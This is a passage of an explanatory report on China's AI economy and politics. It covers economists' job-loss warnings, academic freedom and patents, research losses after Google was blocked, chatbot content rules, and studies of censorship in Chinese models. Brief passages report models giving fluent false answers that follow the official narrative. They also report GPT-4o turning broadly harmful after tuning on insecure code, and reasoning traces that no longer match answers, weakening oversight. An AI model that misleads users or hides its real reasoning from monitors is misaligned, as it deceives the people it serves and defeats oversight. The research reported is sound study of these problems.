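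Economists nevertheless discuss the danger openly, sometimes in the party's own publications. Cai Fang, a former vice-president of CASS, wrote on the front page of a Central Party School newspaper in June 2026 that AI was already displacing older workers and young people with entry-level skills (translated in Guo and Jia, 2026, *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*). Cai wants broader income support, drawing on the idea of a universal basic income, and an unconditional basic pension for all older people.

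Zhou Tianyong used to hold a senior research post at the Central Party School. His *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform* makes the bolder argument that AI adds to growth only if the new income it creates exceeds the wages, rents and returns on capital it removes. Suppose a company replaces staff who earned 100 million yuan with software that creates 60 million yuan of new income. The company may be more productive, but households have less to spend, and other businesses lose customers. Zhou doubts that redistribution would arrive in time, and wants the government to loosen its controls on land and business instead.

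Sinification's *China's AI Jobs Problem*, a survey of such writing from October 2026, finds that nearly all the economists expect AI to hurt employment and incomes in the near term, but they disagree about the long term. Many are unsure when new jobs will appear or who will pay for retraining. Some discuss a tax on monopoly profits from AI, but worry that it would discourage firms from modernising. Other scholars doubt that the damage is visible yet. Yicai Global's *AI's Impact on Employment Not Yet Seen in Global Economic Data* (2026) reports one scholar's view that governments should still prepare a response.

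### Why this criticism is allowed

The party probably tolerates Cai and Zhou largely because they blame a technology for unemployment, whereas Gao questioned the government's honesty. The party also worries about unrest, so it needs to know how many people AI might put out of work. In June 2026 the government announced the first national study of AI's effect on employment.

The warnings seem to have reached the leadership. In guidelines published on 23 October 2026, the State Council told local governments to be careful about how fast they introduce AI in industries that employ many people. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* reports that it also asked for more research on AI and jobs and for changes in how income is distributed. But the guidelines set no general obligations or deadlines for companies, according to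 Infobae's *China pide cautela al sustituir trabajadores por IA* (2026).

Freedom House argues in *The Boomerang Effect of Beijing's Economic Censorship* that suppressing bad news could keep the government from seeing its own mistakes. Leaders also receive confidential reports, but the treatment of Zhu Hengpeng gives researchers at CASS a reason to soften theirs. The October guidelines suggest that advice still gets through when it fits the party's concern for stability.

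Economists may find it harder to advise that AI spending itself is a mistake. Li Daokui doubts that AI and advanced manufacturing can lift the whole economy, while the government aims for AI to reach 90 per cent of society by 2030. A shortage of frank economists could lead the state to spend too much on AI or misdirect the money, though it wouldn't make a Chinese language model any worse. Forecasters abroad face a related problem, because they often use official growth figures to judge how much China can afford to invest.

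Asking who gains from AI becomes risky when it leads to questions about power. Marxism gives Chinese scholars many grounds for criticising companies that replace workers with machines, and the official trade union newspaper criticised such companies in June 2026. The party is less tolerant when people organise. In 2018 police detained Marxist students from Peking University and elsewhere who had supported factory workers trying to set up their own union in Shenzhen.

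AI scientists may also find it hard to speak about the economic effects of their own work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose members include leading computer scientists, updated its code of conduct in 2023. Caixin's *China's Top Academics Told to Toe Party Line With Public Statements* (2023) reported that members must keep their public statements in line with the Central Committee's general policy and may not openly express academic views outside their field. A member who builds language models can publish a paper on how they fail, but could break the code by publicly estimating how many people the models will put out of work.

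## Does restricting inquiry reduce research output?

Countries with more academic freedom file more patents, and Chinese economists published less after they lost access to Google in 2010. Both findings suggest that restrictions have reduced China's research output to some extent. But China's patent filings doubled while its academic freedom was falling, and the clearest evidence of lost output is about the effect of blocking information rather than the effect of fear of punishment.

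### Academic freedom and patents in 157 countries

The broadest test is *Academic Freedom and Innovation*, by David Audretsch and four colleagues. They combined AFI scores with patent records for 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. They measured the quantity of innovation by the number of applications for invention patents, and its quality by how often later patents cited them.

For each country c and year t, they estimated this equation:

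ln(Patents_(c,t+2)) = β·AF_(c,t) + γ_c + α_t + ε_(c,t)

AF is the country's AFI score, measured in standard deviations. γ_c controls for permanent differences between countries, and α_t for anything that affects all countries in the same year. The patents date from two years after the score, because changes in academic freedom take time to affect research. The estimate of β is 0.345. Since the equation uses logarithms, one standard deviation more academic freedom multiplies patent applications by e^0.345, or about 1.41, a rise of 41 per cent. With a five-year gap and the number of patents held constant, one standard deviation more academic freedom went with 29 per cent more citations.

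These figures don't prove that freedom caused the extra patents. A country that becomes freer may also be growing richer, or a government may change its universities because it is unhappy with their results. The researchers therefore used instruments, variables that help predict academic freedom but should have no other connection with patents. Two of the four instruments were based on how democratic the country had been in earlier years, and two on its earlier academic freedom. With these, the estimates ranged from 37 to 61 per cent for patents and from 54 to 216 per cent for citations.

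Neither kind of instrument is fully convincing. Democracy could raise patents in ways other than through academic freedom, for example by making it easier for new firms to enter advanced industries, as Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi argued. Audretsch and colleagues acknowledge that studies disagree about whether democracy affects innovation directly. The problem with using earlier academic freedom is that honest courts or good schools could raise both freedom and patents for decades. When the researchers added income per head, population and migration, one of the estimates based on democracy fell from 61 to 25 per cent, although the sample also shrank. Every version of this test still showed a positive link.

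The link between academic freedom and patents is much stronger among the 25 countries with the most patents, a group that would include China. It slightly reverses among countries outside the top 75. Academic freedom also predicts patents in the same year almost as well as it predicts them two years later, though better research should take time to produce inventions. This may only mean that academic freedom scores change slowly, but it could also mean that something else drives both academic freedom and patents.

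### What the estimate predicts for China

China's AFI score fell by 0.12 between 2011 and 2021. Applying the estimate to China requires converting this fall into standard deviations. The average score in the sample is 0.516, and the lowest is 1.62 standard deviations below it. Scores can't go below zero, so one standard deviation is at most 0.32 and probably about 0.31. China's score therefore fell by 0.12 / 0.31, or about 0.39 standard deviations.

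The predicted effect on patents is

e^(0.345 × −0.39) = 0.87

which means about 13 per cent fewer applications than China would otherwise have had. The estimates with instruments give a loss of 12 to 17 per cent, and the one for the top 25 countries gives 26 per cent.

China's patent office received about 825,000 applications for invention patents in 2013 and about 1.68 million in 2023, two years after the AFI scores for 2011 and 2021 respectively. Applications roughly doubled, although falling academic freedom should have reduced them.

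This gap shows that a country can innovate more while its universities become less free. It is still consistent with the estimate, which compares China with a freer version of itself, not with its own past. If the 13 per cent figure is right, China would have received about 1.92 million applications in 2023 had it kept its 2011 level of academic freedom. Nobody can observe that number, but the calculation shows that academic freedom had a minor influence on the total. On the equation's logarithmic scale, all other changes in China combined pushed applications up about six times as strongly as the loss of freedom pushed them down.

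The same calculation gives a much larger loss for the United States. If its score fell from about 0.8 to 0.4, its patent applications should be about a third lower than otherwise. A fall that large within two years seems very unlikely, which is a reason not to use the 41 per cent figure to predict short-term changes in any one country. The 2023 preprint of *Academic Freedom and Innovation* estimated that a decade of declining academic freedom reduced patents worldwide by 4.0 to 6.7 per cent.

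### Subsidised patents

China's patent count also overstates its growth in innovation. From around 2000, local governments paid firms and universities to apply for patents, and some applicants responded by filing applications for trivial inventions or splitting one idea into several applications. In January 2021 the national patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the end of June and to end all patent subsidies by 2025.

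The doubling is weak evidence that academic freedom doesn't matter, because officials can use subsidies to raise the count without anyone doing better research. Subsidies probably don't explain the whole increase, though. Since 2019, applicants from China have filed more international patent applications than those from any other country. International applications cost more than domestic ones, although local governments subsidised some of them too.

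Citations are a better measure of patents' usefulness than the number of patents. The main estimate implies that China's loss of academic freedom reduced its patent citations by about 10 per cent. But citation counts can also mislead, because they rise when many low-value patents cite one another.

### China without Google

A country's academic freedom usually changes slowly, along with much else. The loss of Google was sudden, which makes its effects easier to isolate.

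Google opened its Chinese search site in 2006, and by the end of 2009 it had about 40 per cent of the market, while its Chinese rival Baidu had 58 per cent. In January 2010, after a cyber-attack from China and the hacking of human rights activists' accounts, Google decided to stop censoring its results. In March it began sending Chinese users to its Hong Kong site, but the authorities blocked that site too, and from 30 June Google's search engine was very hard to reach from the mainland. On 1 June 2014 users in China lost access to all of Google's services.

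*Shadow of the great firewall* (Zheng and Wang, 2020) studied the 2014 block. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2022) examined how the loss of Google's search engine affected companies, and *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* (Hussinger and Palladini, 2024) studied the effect of that loss on academic economists.

| Study | Event | Affected group | Comparison group | Result |
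|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Wang | Block of all Google services, June 2014 | Inventors in China who applied for US patents | Similar inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore | Inventors searched less widely for ideas |
| Kong and colleagues | Loss of Google search, 2010 | Firms that relied heavily on foreign knowledge | Firms that relied on it less | A larger fall in patents and in citations per patent |
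| Hussinger and Palladini | Loss of Google search, 2010 | 1,141 economists at mainland universities | 1,004 economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan | 28 per cent fewer publications and 30 per cent fewer citations |

After China blocked Google, inventors there could still reach most of the same scientific and technical information through other websites. Zheng and Wang argue that Google mattered because it helped people find and understand knowledge outside their own field. Without it, inventors drew on ideas closer to what they already knew, and their inventions had less economic value. The effect was smaller for inventors with many collaborators and larger in technologies close to basic science.

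Kong and colleagues found that the affected firms cited fewer foreign patents and got less innovation out of what they spent. These effects lasted, and they were worse in industries where foreign technology dominated and for firms with few other sources of foreign information.

### How difference-in-differences works

All three studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Beraja and colleagues used the same method to study police contracts.

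Hussinger and Palladini counted each economist's papers in English-language journals from 2007 to 2017 and divided the credit among co-authors, so a paper by two people counted as half a paper for each.

| Papers per economist per year | Mainland China | Hong Kong and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loss of Google | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| After the loss of Google | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Change | −0.07 | 0.00 |

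The output of economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan shows what would probably have happened on the mainland if people there had kept access to Google. It didn't change, so the estimated effect of losing Google is the whole mainland decline of 0.07 papers a year, or about 27 per cent.

The comparison group matters more for citations. Mainland economists' citations fell by 44 per cent, but those of economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Google still worked, also fell by 25 per cent. Dividing the share of citations the mainland economists kept by the share the others kept (0.56 / 0.75) gives about 0.75, so the loss of Google accounts for a fall of about 25 per cent.

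The main estimates come from a regression that also takes account of each economist's usual output and of changes that affected everyone in a given year:

Expected output_(i,t) = exp(β·Treat_i·Post_t + Γ_i + φ_t)

Treat is 1 for economists on the mainland, and Post is 1 from 2011 onwards. Γ_i stands for everything permanent about economist i, such as talent, and φ_t for everything that affects all the economists in year t. For publications, β is −0.331, and e^−0.331 is 0.72, a fall of 28 per cent. The same calculation gives a fall of 30 per cent for citations.

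Economists whose earlier work had the most citations per paper lost almost 40 per cent of their publications, while those with the fewest lost 20 per cent. Working at one of China's elite universities made no difference. Economists with foreign co-authors lost a smaller share, 20 per cent, probably because those co-authors could tell them about new work.

### Could something else explain the fall?

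Difference-in-differences works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the event. Nobody can check this directly, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before the event. The economists pass this test for 2007 to 2009, though three years is a short record.

The assumption also fails if something else affected mainland publications at the same time. Hussinger and Palladini know of no major policy change that would have done so, but they acknowledge that smaller ones could have contributed. One possible cause is political, since all five AFI indicators for China began to fall faster around 2010. Some of the 28 per cent could therefore reflect researchers' growing caution, especially in a social science.

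Two findings make a purely political explanation less likely. The effect on publications had faded by 2017, although political control kept tightening. The economists also began to cite older papers, as one would expect if they had trouble finding new ones.

The fall was also surprisingly fast. Publications had already dropped by about 27 per cent in 2011, although economics journals can take more than a year to publish a paper. The researchers suggest that authors without Google struggled to answer reviewers' final comments on nearly finished papers. This is possible, but later rounds of review usually involve smaller changes, so it's hard to believe they account for such a large drop.

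The size of the effect depends on the method. When the researchers gave more weight to comparison economists whose earlier records resembled those of mainland economists, the estimated loss fell from 0.08 to 0.04 papers a year but remained statistically significant.

The researchers dropped anyone who moved between countries or held posts both in China and abroad, so that they could be sure where people were working. This excluded many of the scholars with the strongest international ties. When the researchers analyzed scholars with posts in both places separately, they found no clear loss.

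The studies disagree on whether local internet controls mattered. Kong and colleagues found larger effects on firms in regions with their own web filters, while Hussinger and Palladini found no such difference among economists. This may be because firms and scholars search differently, but the disagreement leaves some doubt about how the block affected them.

If Chinese inventors had already lost most of their access in 2010, the years before 2014 are a poor baseline, and Zheng and Wang may have measured only the effect of the last part of the loss. Their estimate would then be too small.

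Unlike the other two studies, the comparison of firms sets those that relied more on foreign knowledge against those that relied less, so an economic slump that hit all Chinese firms equally would not affect its result. The result could still reflect a policy aimed at firms that used foreign technology.

Taken together, the studies make a good case that losing Google harmed Chinese research, even though the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

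### Are AI researchers less exposed?

None of the three studies examines AI researchers separately, and they find much of their reading in different places than economists do. AI researchers post new papers on arXiv, which is free and accessible in China, and share code on GitHub. The main AI conferences also put their papers online for free. China blocked GitHub for a few days in January 2013 but restored access after complaints from programmers, including Kai-Fu Lee. The state has an interest in keeping such tools available, and it has restricted them less than it has restricted Google.

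Access to individual websites may not make up for losing Google, however. Economists could still visit journals' websites after 2010, but they published less. An AI researcher who reads new papers every morning will hear about the latest language models without Google, but may miss a useful idea from neuroscience or statistics. If Zheng and Wang are right that technologies close to basic science suffered most, AI could be quite vulnerable too. China Digital Times quotes a Chinese academic who said it was very hard to lead world research without knowing what other countries had achieved.

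In 2023, people in mainland China also lost direct access to Hugging Face, the main international website for sharing AI models. Chinese developers could still use copies of the site or Alibaba's alternative, ModelScope, so this probably inconvenienced them more than it limited what they could learn.

Virtual private networks (VPNs), which send internet traffic through a server abroad, can get around the blocks. A 2015 survey of 371 staff and students at Tsinghua University found that only 26 per cent could regularly use them to get past the controls, and that none of the common methods worked well. Tsinghua is one of China's best universities for computer science, so most people elsewhere probably had less access. AI engineers are better than most people at setting up a VPN, and large companies can lease approved international connections. But people who use an unapproved VPN can be fined,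 and in 2023 the authorities ordered a programmer to hand over more than a million yuan that he had earned while using one.

Some evidence on programmers comes from Italy, where OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT for most of April 2023 after an order from the data protection authority. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that bypass blocks. This suggests programmers adapt quickly, though the Italian ban was short and nobody risked punishment for evading it.

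AI researchers in China have probably lost less than the economists did. Many have foreign co-authors or studied abroad, and economists with those ties lost less. AI researchers also publish their work more openly. If each of them lost 20 per cent of their output, as economists with foreign co-authors did, the loss would still be serious, but China could afford to make up the total by employing 25 per cent more researchers. A leading scientist who loses 40 per cent would be harder to replace, because few people of that ability are available to hire. The loss is therefore more likely to show in original ideas than in the number of papers.

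### Blocked information and punished speech

When a search engine becomes unavailable, everyone who needs it loses time looking for papers, whatever they think of the party. Punishment for speech affects researchers differently depending on what they want to say, and it can lead them to drop a question or leave out a result even if they have read all the relevant work.

The Google studies measure the first kind of harm but provide little evidence about the second. Mainland economists already risked punishment for political speech before 2010, and a difference-in-differences estimate removes the effect of anything that stays constant. Even if that risk had kept each economist's output at half of what it would otherwise have been throughout the study, the estimated effect of losing Google would still be 28 per cent.

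The remedies also differ. A VPN gives a researcher access to foreign papers, but it doesn't make it safer to publish an awkward finding. Someone could therefore accept all three studies and still reject the "captive mind" argument. The reverse is also possible, since fear could harm research even where the internet is open.

A direct test would follow researchers in technical subjects before and after their university punished a colleague for political speech, and compare them with similar researchers at universities that had punished no one for it. If the first group moved towards politically safer topics or produced fewer highly cited papers, fear would be the likely reason, because both groups would have the same access to information.

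The nearest available evidence comes from Audretsch and colleagues, who tested each of the AFI's five indicators separately. An increase of one standard deviation in freedom of academic and cultural expression, which includes publicly criticising the government, was associated with about 18 per cent more patents, compared with 35 to 45 per cent for the other four indicators. This fits the view that engineers can produce plenty of inventions without being free to criticise their rulers. But freedom of expression was about as strongly associated with citations as the other indicators were, so the freedom to criticise may matter more for the quality of inventions than for their number. The evidence for this is thin, because countries that restrict one of the five freedoms usually restrict the others too.

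## What political content rules do to Chinese AI models

AI researchers can avoid politics in their papers, but a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public can't, because some users will ask about Taiwan or the Tiananmen protests of 1989. China therefore regulates what chatbots may answer. The rules make Chinese models unreliable on Chinese politics, but there is much less evidence that they make the models worse at anything else.

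### What a developer must do before release

The basic rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before they launch. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that 238 services registered in 2024.

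A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), turns these principles into tests. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
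- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation;
- two kinds of inaccurate or useless answers in services with high safety requirements, such as medical advice.

Regulators in most countries worry about many of these risks, but the political controls come mainly from the first group, which also covers harm to national unity, social stability and the country's image.

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Threshold |
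|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | Reject the source if over 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
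| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent rule for answers are among the standard's main requirements. The other thresholds come from an appendix of reference methods. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear whether China can enforce the stricter parts on companies that compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

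An earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), explains how the tests fit into registration. TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The developer tests its own model or hires an outside agency, then submits a report with its registration. If it tests the model itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign the report.

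The 2024 version also barred developers from training on information that China blocks online and from building services on another company's unregistered model. Neither rule is in the requirements of the 2025 standard. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft the 2025 standard.

A model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 test questions and still pass. Of 300 questions that it should answer, it may refuse only 15. These questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so the developer has to teach the model acceptable answers instead of making it refuse every question about China.

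The standard applies to services for the public, so it doesn't stop a laboratory from training an uncensored model for its own research.

### Where the controls act

Developers can control political content at three points. They can filter the training data, so that the model never learns certain facts. After the initial training, they can tune the model on examples of approved answers and refusals. Once the service is running, they can also filter what users type and what the model produces. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a new topic and erasing the conversation.

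People who download an open-weight model and run it themselves avoid any filter on the company's servers, but not the effects of training. The standard applies its 90 per cent rule to the model's output before any further processing, so a developer can't meet it with a filter alone. This may help explain why some downloaded Chinese models still avoid political subjects. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traced censorship in DeepSeek's R1 to the model itself as well as to the company's online service.

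### How often the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each one in up to 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They measured the refusal rate, which is the share of questions a model declines to answer, and the share of answers that contained none of the key facts.

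| Model, asked in Chinese | Refusal rate | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan (2023) | 60% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | about 8% |
| American models (2023 and 2025) | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

Some inaccurate answers left out the main point, and others were made up. One Chinese model described the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

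Chinese models might also do badly because they are technically weaker or serve a different market. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as regulations and top leaders, that a weak model should still struggle with. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions.

The Chinese text used for training could also explain the difference, since censors have already removed much of the political material from it. Pan and Xu tested this by asking every model except Ernie Bot the same questions in English. All of these models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. Training text therefore seems to explain only part of the gap between Chinese and American models.

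ChatGLM, whose tested version came out before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least often of the Chinese models. That fits the idea that the rules cause refusals, but ChatGLM also began as a university project, which may have made its developers less cautious. Pan and Xu say their comparison can't prove the rules are the cause. Their study appeared in 2026, but seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the other two from 2025, so the percentages don't describe current models.

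### What DeepSeek's reasoning contained

DeepSeek's R1 shows its reasoning before it answers, and Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used this in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. In February and March 2025 they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that China had censored and on 20 harmless topics.

R1 gave no answer on 12 topics. On another 72, or 11 per cent, its reasoning included words from the question but its answer included none of them. This is a crude measure, because an answer can discuss a subject in other words. But there were no such cases among the harmless topics, and the rates were highest in law, politics and history.

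Qiu and colleagues also found no censorship on the 22 science and technology topics. If R1 censored these topics as often as the whole set, the chance of finding none censored would be only about 5 per cent, so R1 probably censors technical subjects less.

R1 refused much less often in Qiu and colleagues' study than the DeepSeek model did in Pan and Xu's, probably in large part because the questions differed. Many of Pan and Xu's questions were about dissidents and protests, while Qiu and colleagues asked for comments on a wide range of social issues.

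### Answers that follow the official narrative

Newer studies examine models that answer political questions but follow the party's account. For *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both languages, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini got full marks. The highest-scoring Chinese model, MiniMax M2, scored 5 in Chinese and 6 in English, compared with 4 and 3 for the French model Mistral Large 3.

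A model had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass a question, so the test measured agreement with one side of a dispute as well as accuracy. Most governments don't formally recognise Taiwan as a state, and a careful answer that set out both positions could fail.

Ko also claims that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias, but the scores in the paper differ between languages for only 12. DeepSeek Chat scored 5 in Chinese and 1 in English, which Ko takes as a possible sign of propaganda aimed at foreigners. That was the only difference Ko found to be statistically significant, and it is based on four questions. An exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives a p-value of 0.125, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

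Yang and colleagues showed 200 politically sensitive or related pictures to seven Chinese and two other open-weight models that describe images. They also ran tests with text alone and with altered images, and collected 21,708 answers in all. Two AI systems judged whether each answer promoted the Chinese government's account. One answer described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade.

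Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, answers that followed the official narrative became much more common, while refusals mostly declined.

| Model | Follows the official narrative | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

A user can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but someone who doesn't know the history may believe a fluent false answer. The 5 per cent limit on refusing permitted questions gives developers a reason to shift their models from refusing to answering, though Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the rule caused the change. The four models also differ in size and design. All are small, so Alibaba's largest models may behave differently.

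The comparison between countries is less certain. Chinese models followed the official narrative 3.2 times as often as the others when scored by the main AI judge, but only 1.6 times as often when scored by the second. Yang and colleagues tested only two non-Chinese models, and the difference was not statistically significant when they compared whole models. The judges also missed more than half of the cases that human experts identified in a sample, so the real rates are probably higher. The non-Chinese models followed the narrative in 6.4 per cent of answers in Chinese and 1.6 per cent in English, which suggests that some of this behaviour comes from Chinese text that developers everywhere use for training.

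### Criticism and organising

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether Chinese models are cautious about politics in particular or about everything. They compared four Chinese and four American models on 58 political requests that could help an authoritarian government or movement and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests than for the others.

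The gap could be due to chance, because there are only eight models. Liu and colleagues considered all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight "Chinese", and about 24 per cent of those labellings gave a gap at least as large as the real one.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it compares each model with itself. Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity took place in Beijing and Shanghai than in Washington and Atlanta or in invented cities. They also refused requests that involved organising people more often than requests that only criticised the government, even when the organisers supported it.

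This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but deleted posts that could bring people together. It also suggests that a list of forbidden subjects, like the one Miller gave, is incomplete, because a request about an ordinary subject can be sensitive if it involves organising people. The models also refused some mild criticism. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers block more than necessary because they risk punishment for letting forbidden content through.

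### The cost of compliance

No reliable public figure exists for what these rules cost a company, but the standard gives some idea of the work. For a text model, people must check at least 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions. At two minutes each, these 5,600 checks would take one person about 187 hours, or roughly five weeks, which would cost very little compared with training a leading model.

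Filtering all the training data adds to a developer's costs. People must also review every example used to tune the model for safety, and the developer needs monitoring staff and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it should update every week. Much of this costs a small company as much as a large one, so the rules favour large companies. But American developers also pay to filter data and test for harmful answers, so only the political part is an extra burden for Chinese developers.

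The CAC can give companies more compliance work after they release a model. Pan and Xu describe a campaign it ran from April to July 2025, in which Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its software for blocking political and pornographic content.

The clearest delay was to Baidu's Ernie Bot, which the company presented in March 2023 but opened to the general public only on 31 August, about two weeks after the new rules took effect. Baidu's engineers could keep improving the model in the meantime, so the company probably lost more in users and feedback than in research time. Later releases came much faster. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1, which it built on V3, less than four weeks later. Under the 2025 standard, developers need procedures for repeating their own safety assessment after an important update, but the standard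 does not set a waiting period.

### What happens when someone removes the censorship

Open-weight models allow a more direct test, because anyone can retrain them to answer forbidden questions and see whether they get better at other tasks. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 without the political censorship. Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored topics, and its engineers trained the model further on about 40,000 prompts. The company reported that the new version answered the political questions and did about as well as the original on math and reasoning tests.

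Perplexity found that removing R1's censorship did not raise these scores, which is weak evidence that the tuning that made R1 avoid politics had not also weakened its reasoning. But Perplexity was testing its own product, and the tests contain few questions about Chinese politics. Retraining also can't restore everything that DeepSeek may have filtered out of the original training data.

Censorship may return after it is removed from a model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that a smaller version of R1 1776 again gave refusals that matched the party's position after it was compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

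### Must a model that follows the official narrative reason worse?

Lukianoff and Thierer's claim that political evasion makes a model less trustworthy in general is plausible, because a model that learns a false account of one event may have to distort others to stay consistent. Training can also have unintended effects. When Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

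In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published evidence of a similar effect in R1. The model produced code with security flaws in 19 per cent of cases when requests contained no political words. The figure rose to 27 per cent when CrowdStrike asked for code for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike couldn't show why, but an unintended effect of political training is a plausible explanation. This effect would not reach a programmer who never mentions Tibet or another sensitive subject.

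Other evidence suggests that a model can retain a fact and still leave it out of an answer. In the audit by Qiu and colleagues, R1's reasoning often contained material that its answer omitted. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models could distinguish criticism from organising when asked to classify requests, even though they sometimes refused both. The official narrative became more common in newer Qwen models, with no sign that better technology reduces it. In January 2025, R1's reasoning rivalled that of leading American models.

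Such a model therefore need not reason worse in general. A false account of the Tiananmen protests doesn't affect a proof in geometry, because no step of the proof depends on it. The damage is likely to be greatest where the answer depends on political facts, such as in forecasting Chinese economic policy or explaining how police use surveillance. But the model can also refuse harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao.

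A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same computers, one with the political rules and one without, and compare them on many subjects. A Chinese laboratory could do this privately, since the standard covers only public services, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

Political tuning could also make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do. Safety researchers often read a model's reasoning to look for signs of deception, which works best when the answer follows from the reasoning. Training a model to leave out politically awkward conclusions weakens that link, at least on those subjects.

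## Travel controls on AI researchers

Since early 2026 the Chinese government has reportedly required some of the people who build the country's AI models to get permission before going abroad. In September 2026 a new regulation explicitly gave ministries the power to impose exit bans, which stop people from leaving the country, on citizens who break technology export rules. The regulation is public, but the evidence for the permission system comes from unnamed sources.

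### From advice to permission

In March 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States because they feared data leaks, technology theft and staff poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some engineers at private firms also had to report their foreign trips but didn't necessarily need approval.

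In May 2026, Bloomberg reported stricter controls in an article that The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. It said that selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg's sources couldn't say how many people this affects or which roles officials might add.

In its next report, which etnet's *【ＡＩ】彭博：中國升級頂尖AI人才海外出行限制，配偶子女也受限* (2026) relayed on 28 September, Bloomberg said that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need approval, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) adds that officials had already notified several people and planned to expand the list over time.

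| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Unnamed sources |
| Early 2026 | Approval for selected staff at private firms | Unnamed sources, reported in May |
| March 2026 | Exit bans on two founders of the startup Manus | Unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | Published law |
| September 2026 | Approval for some executives' families | Unnamed sources, reported on 28 September |

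The industry ministry didn't answer Bloomberg's questions about either report. The reports are believable because they are consistent with each other and because China has long had similar controls in other sectors. But both accounts of the approval system come from one news agency, perhaps from the same sources, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

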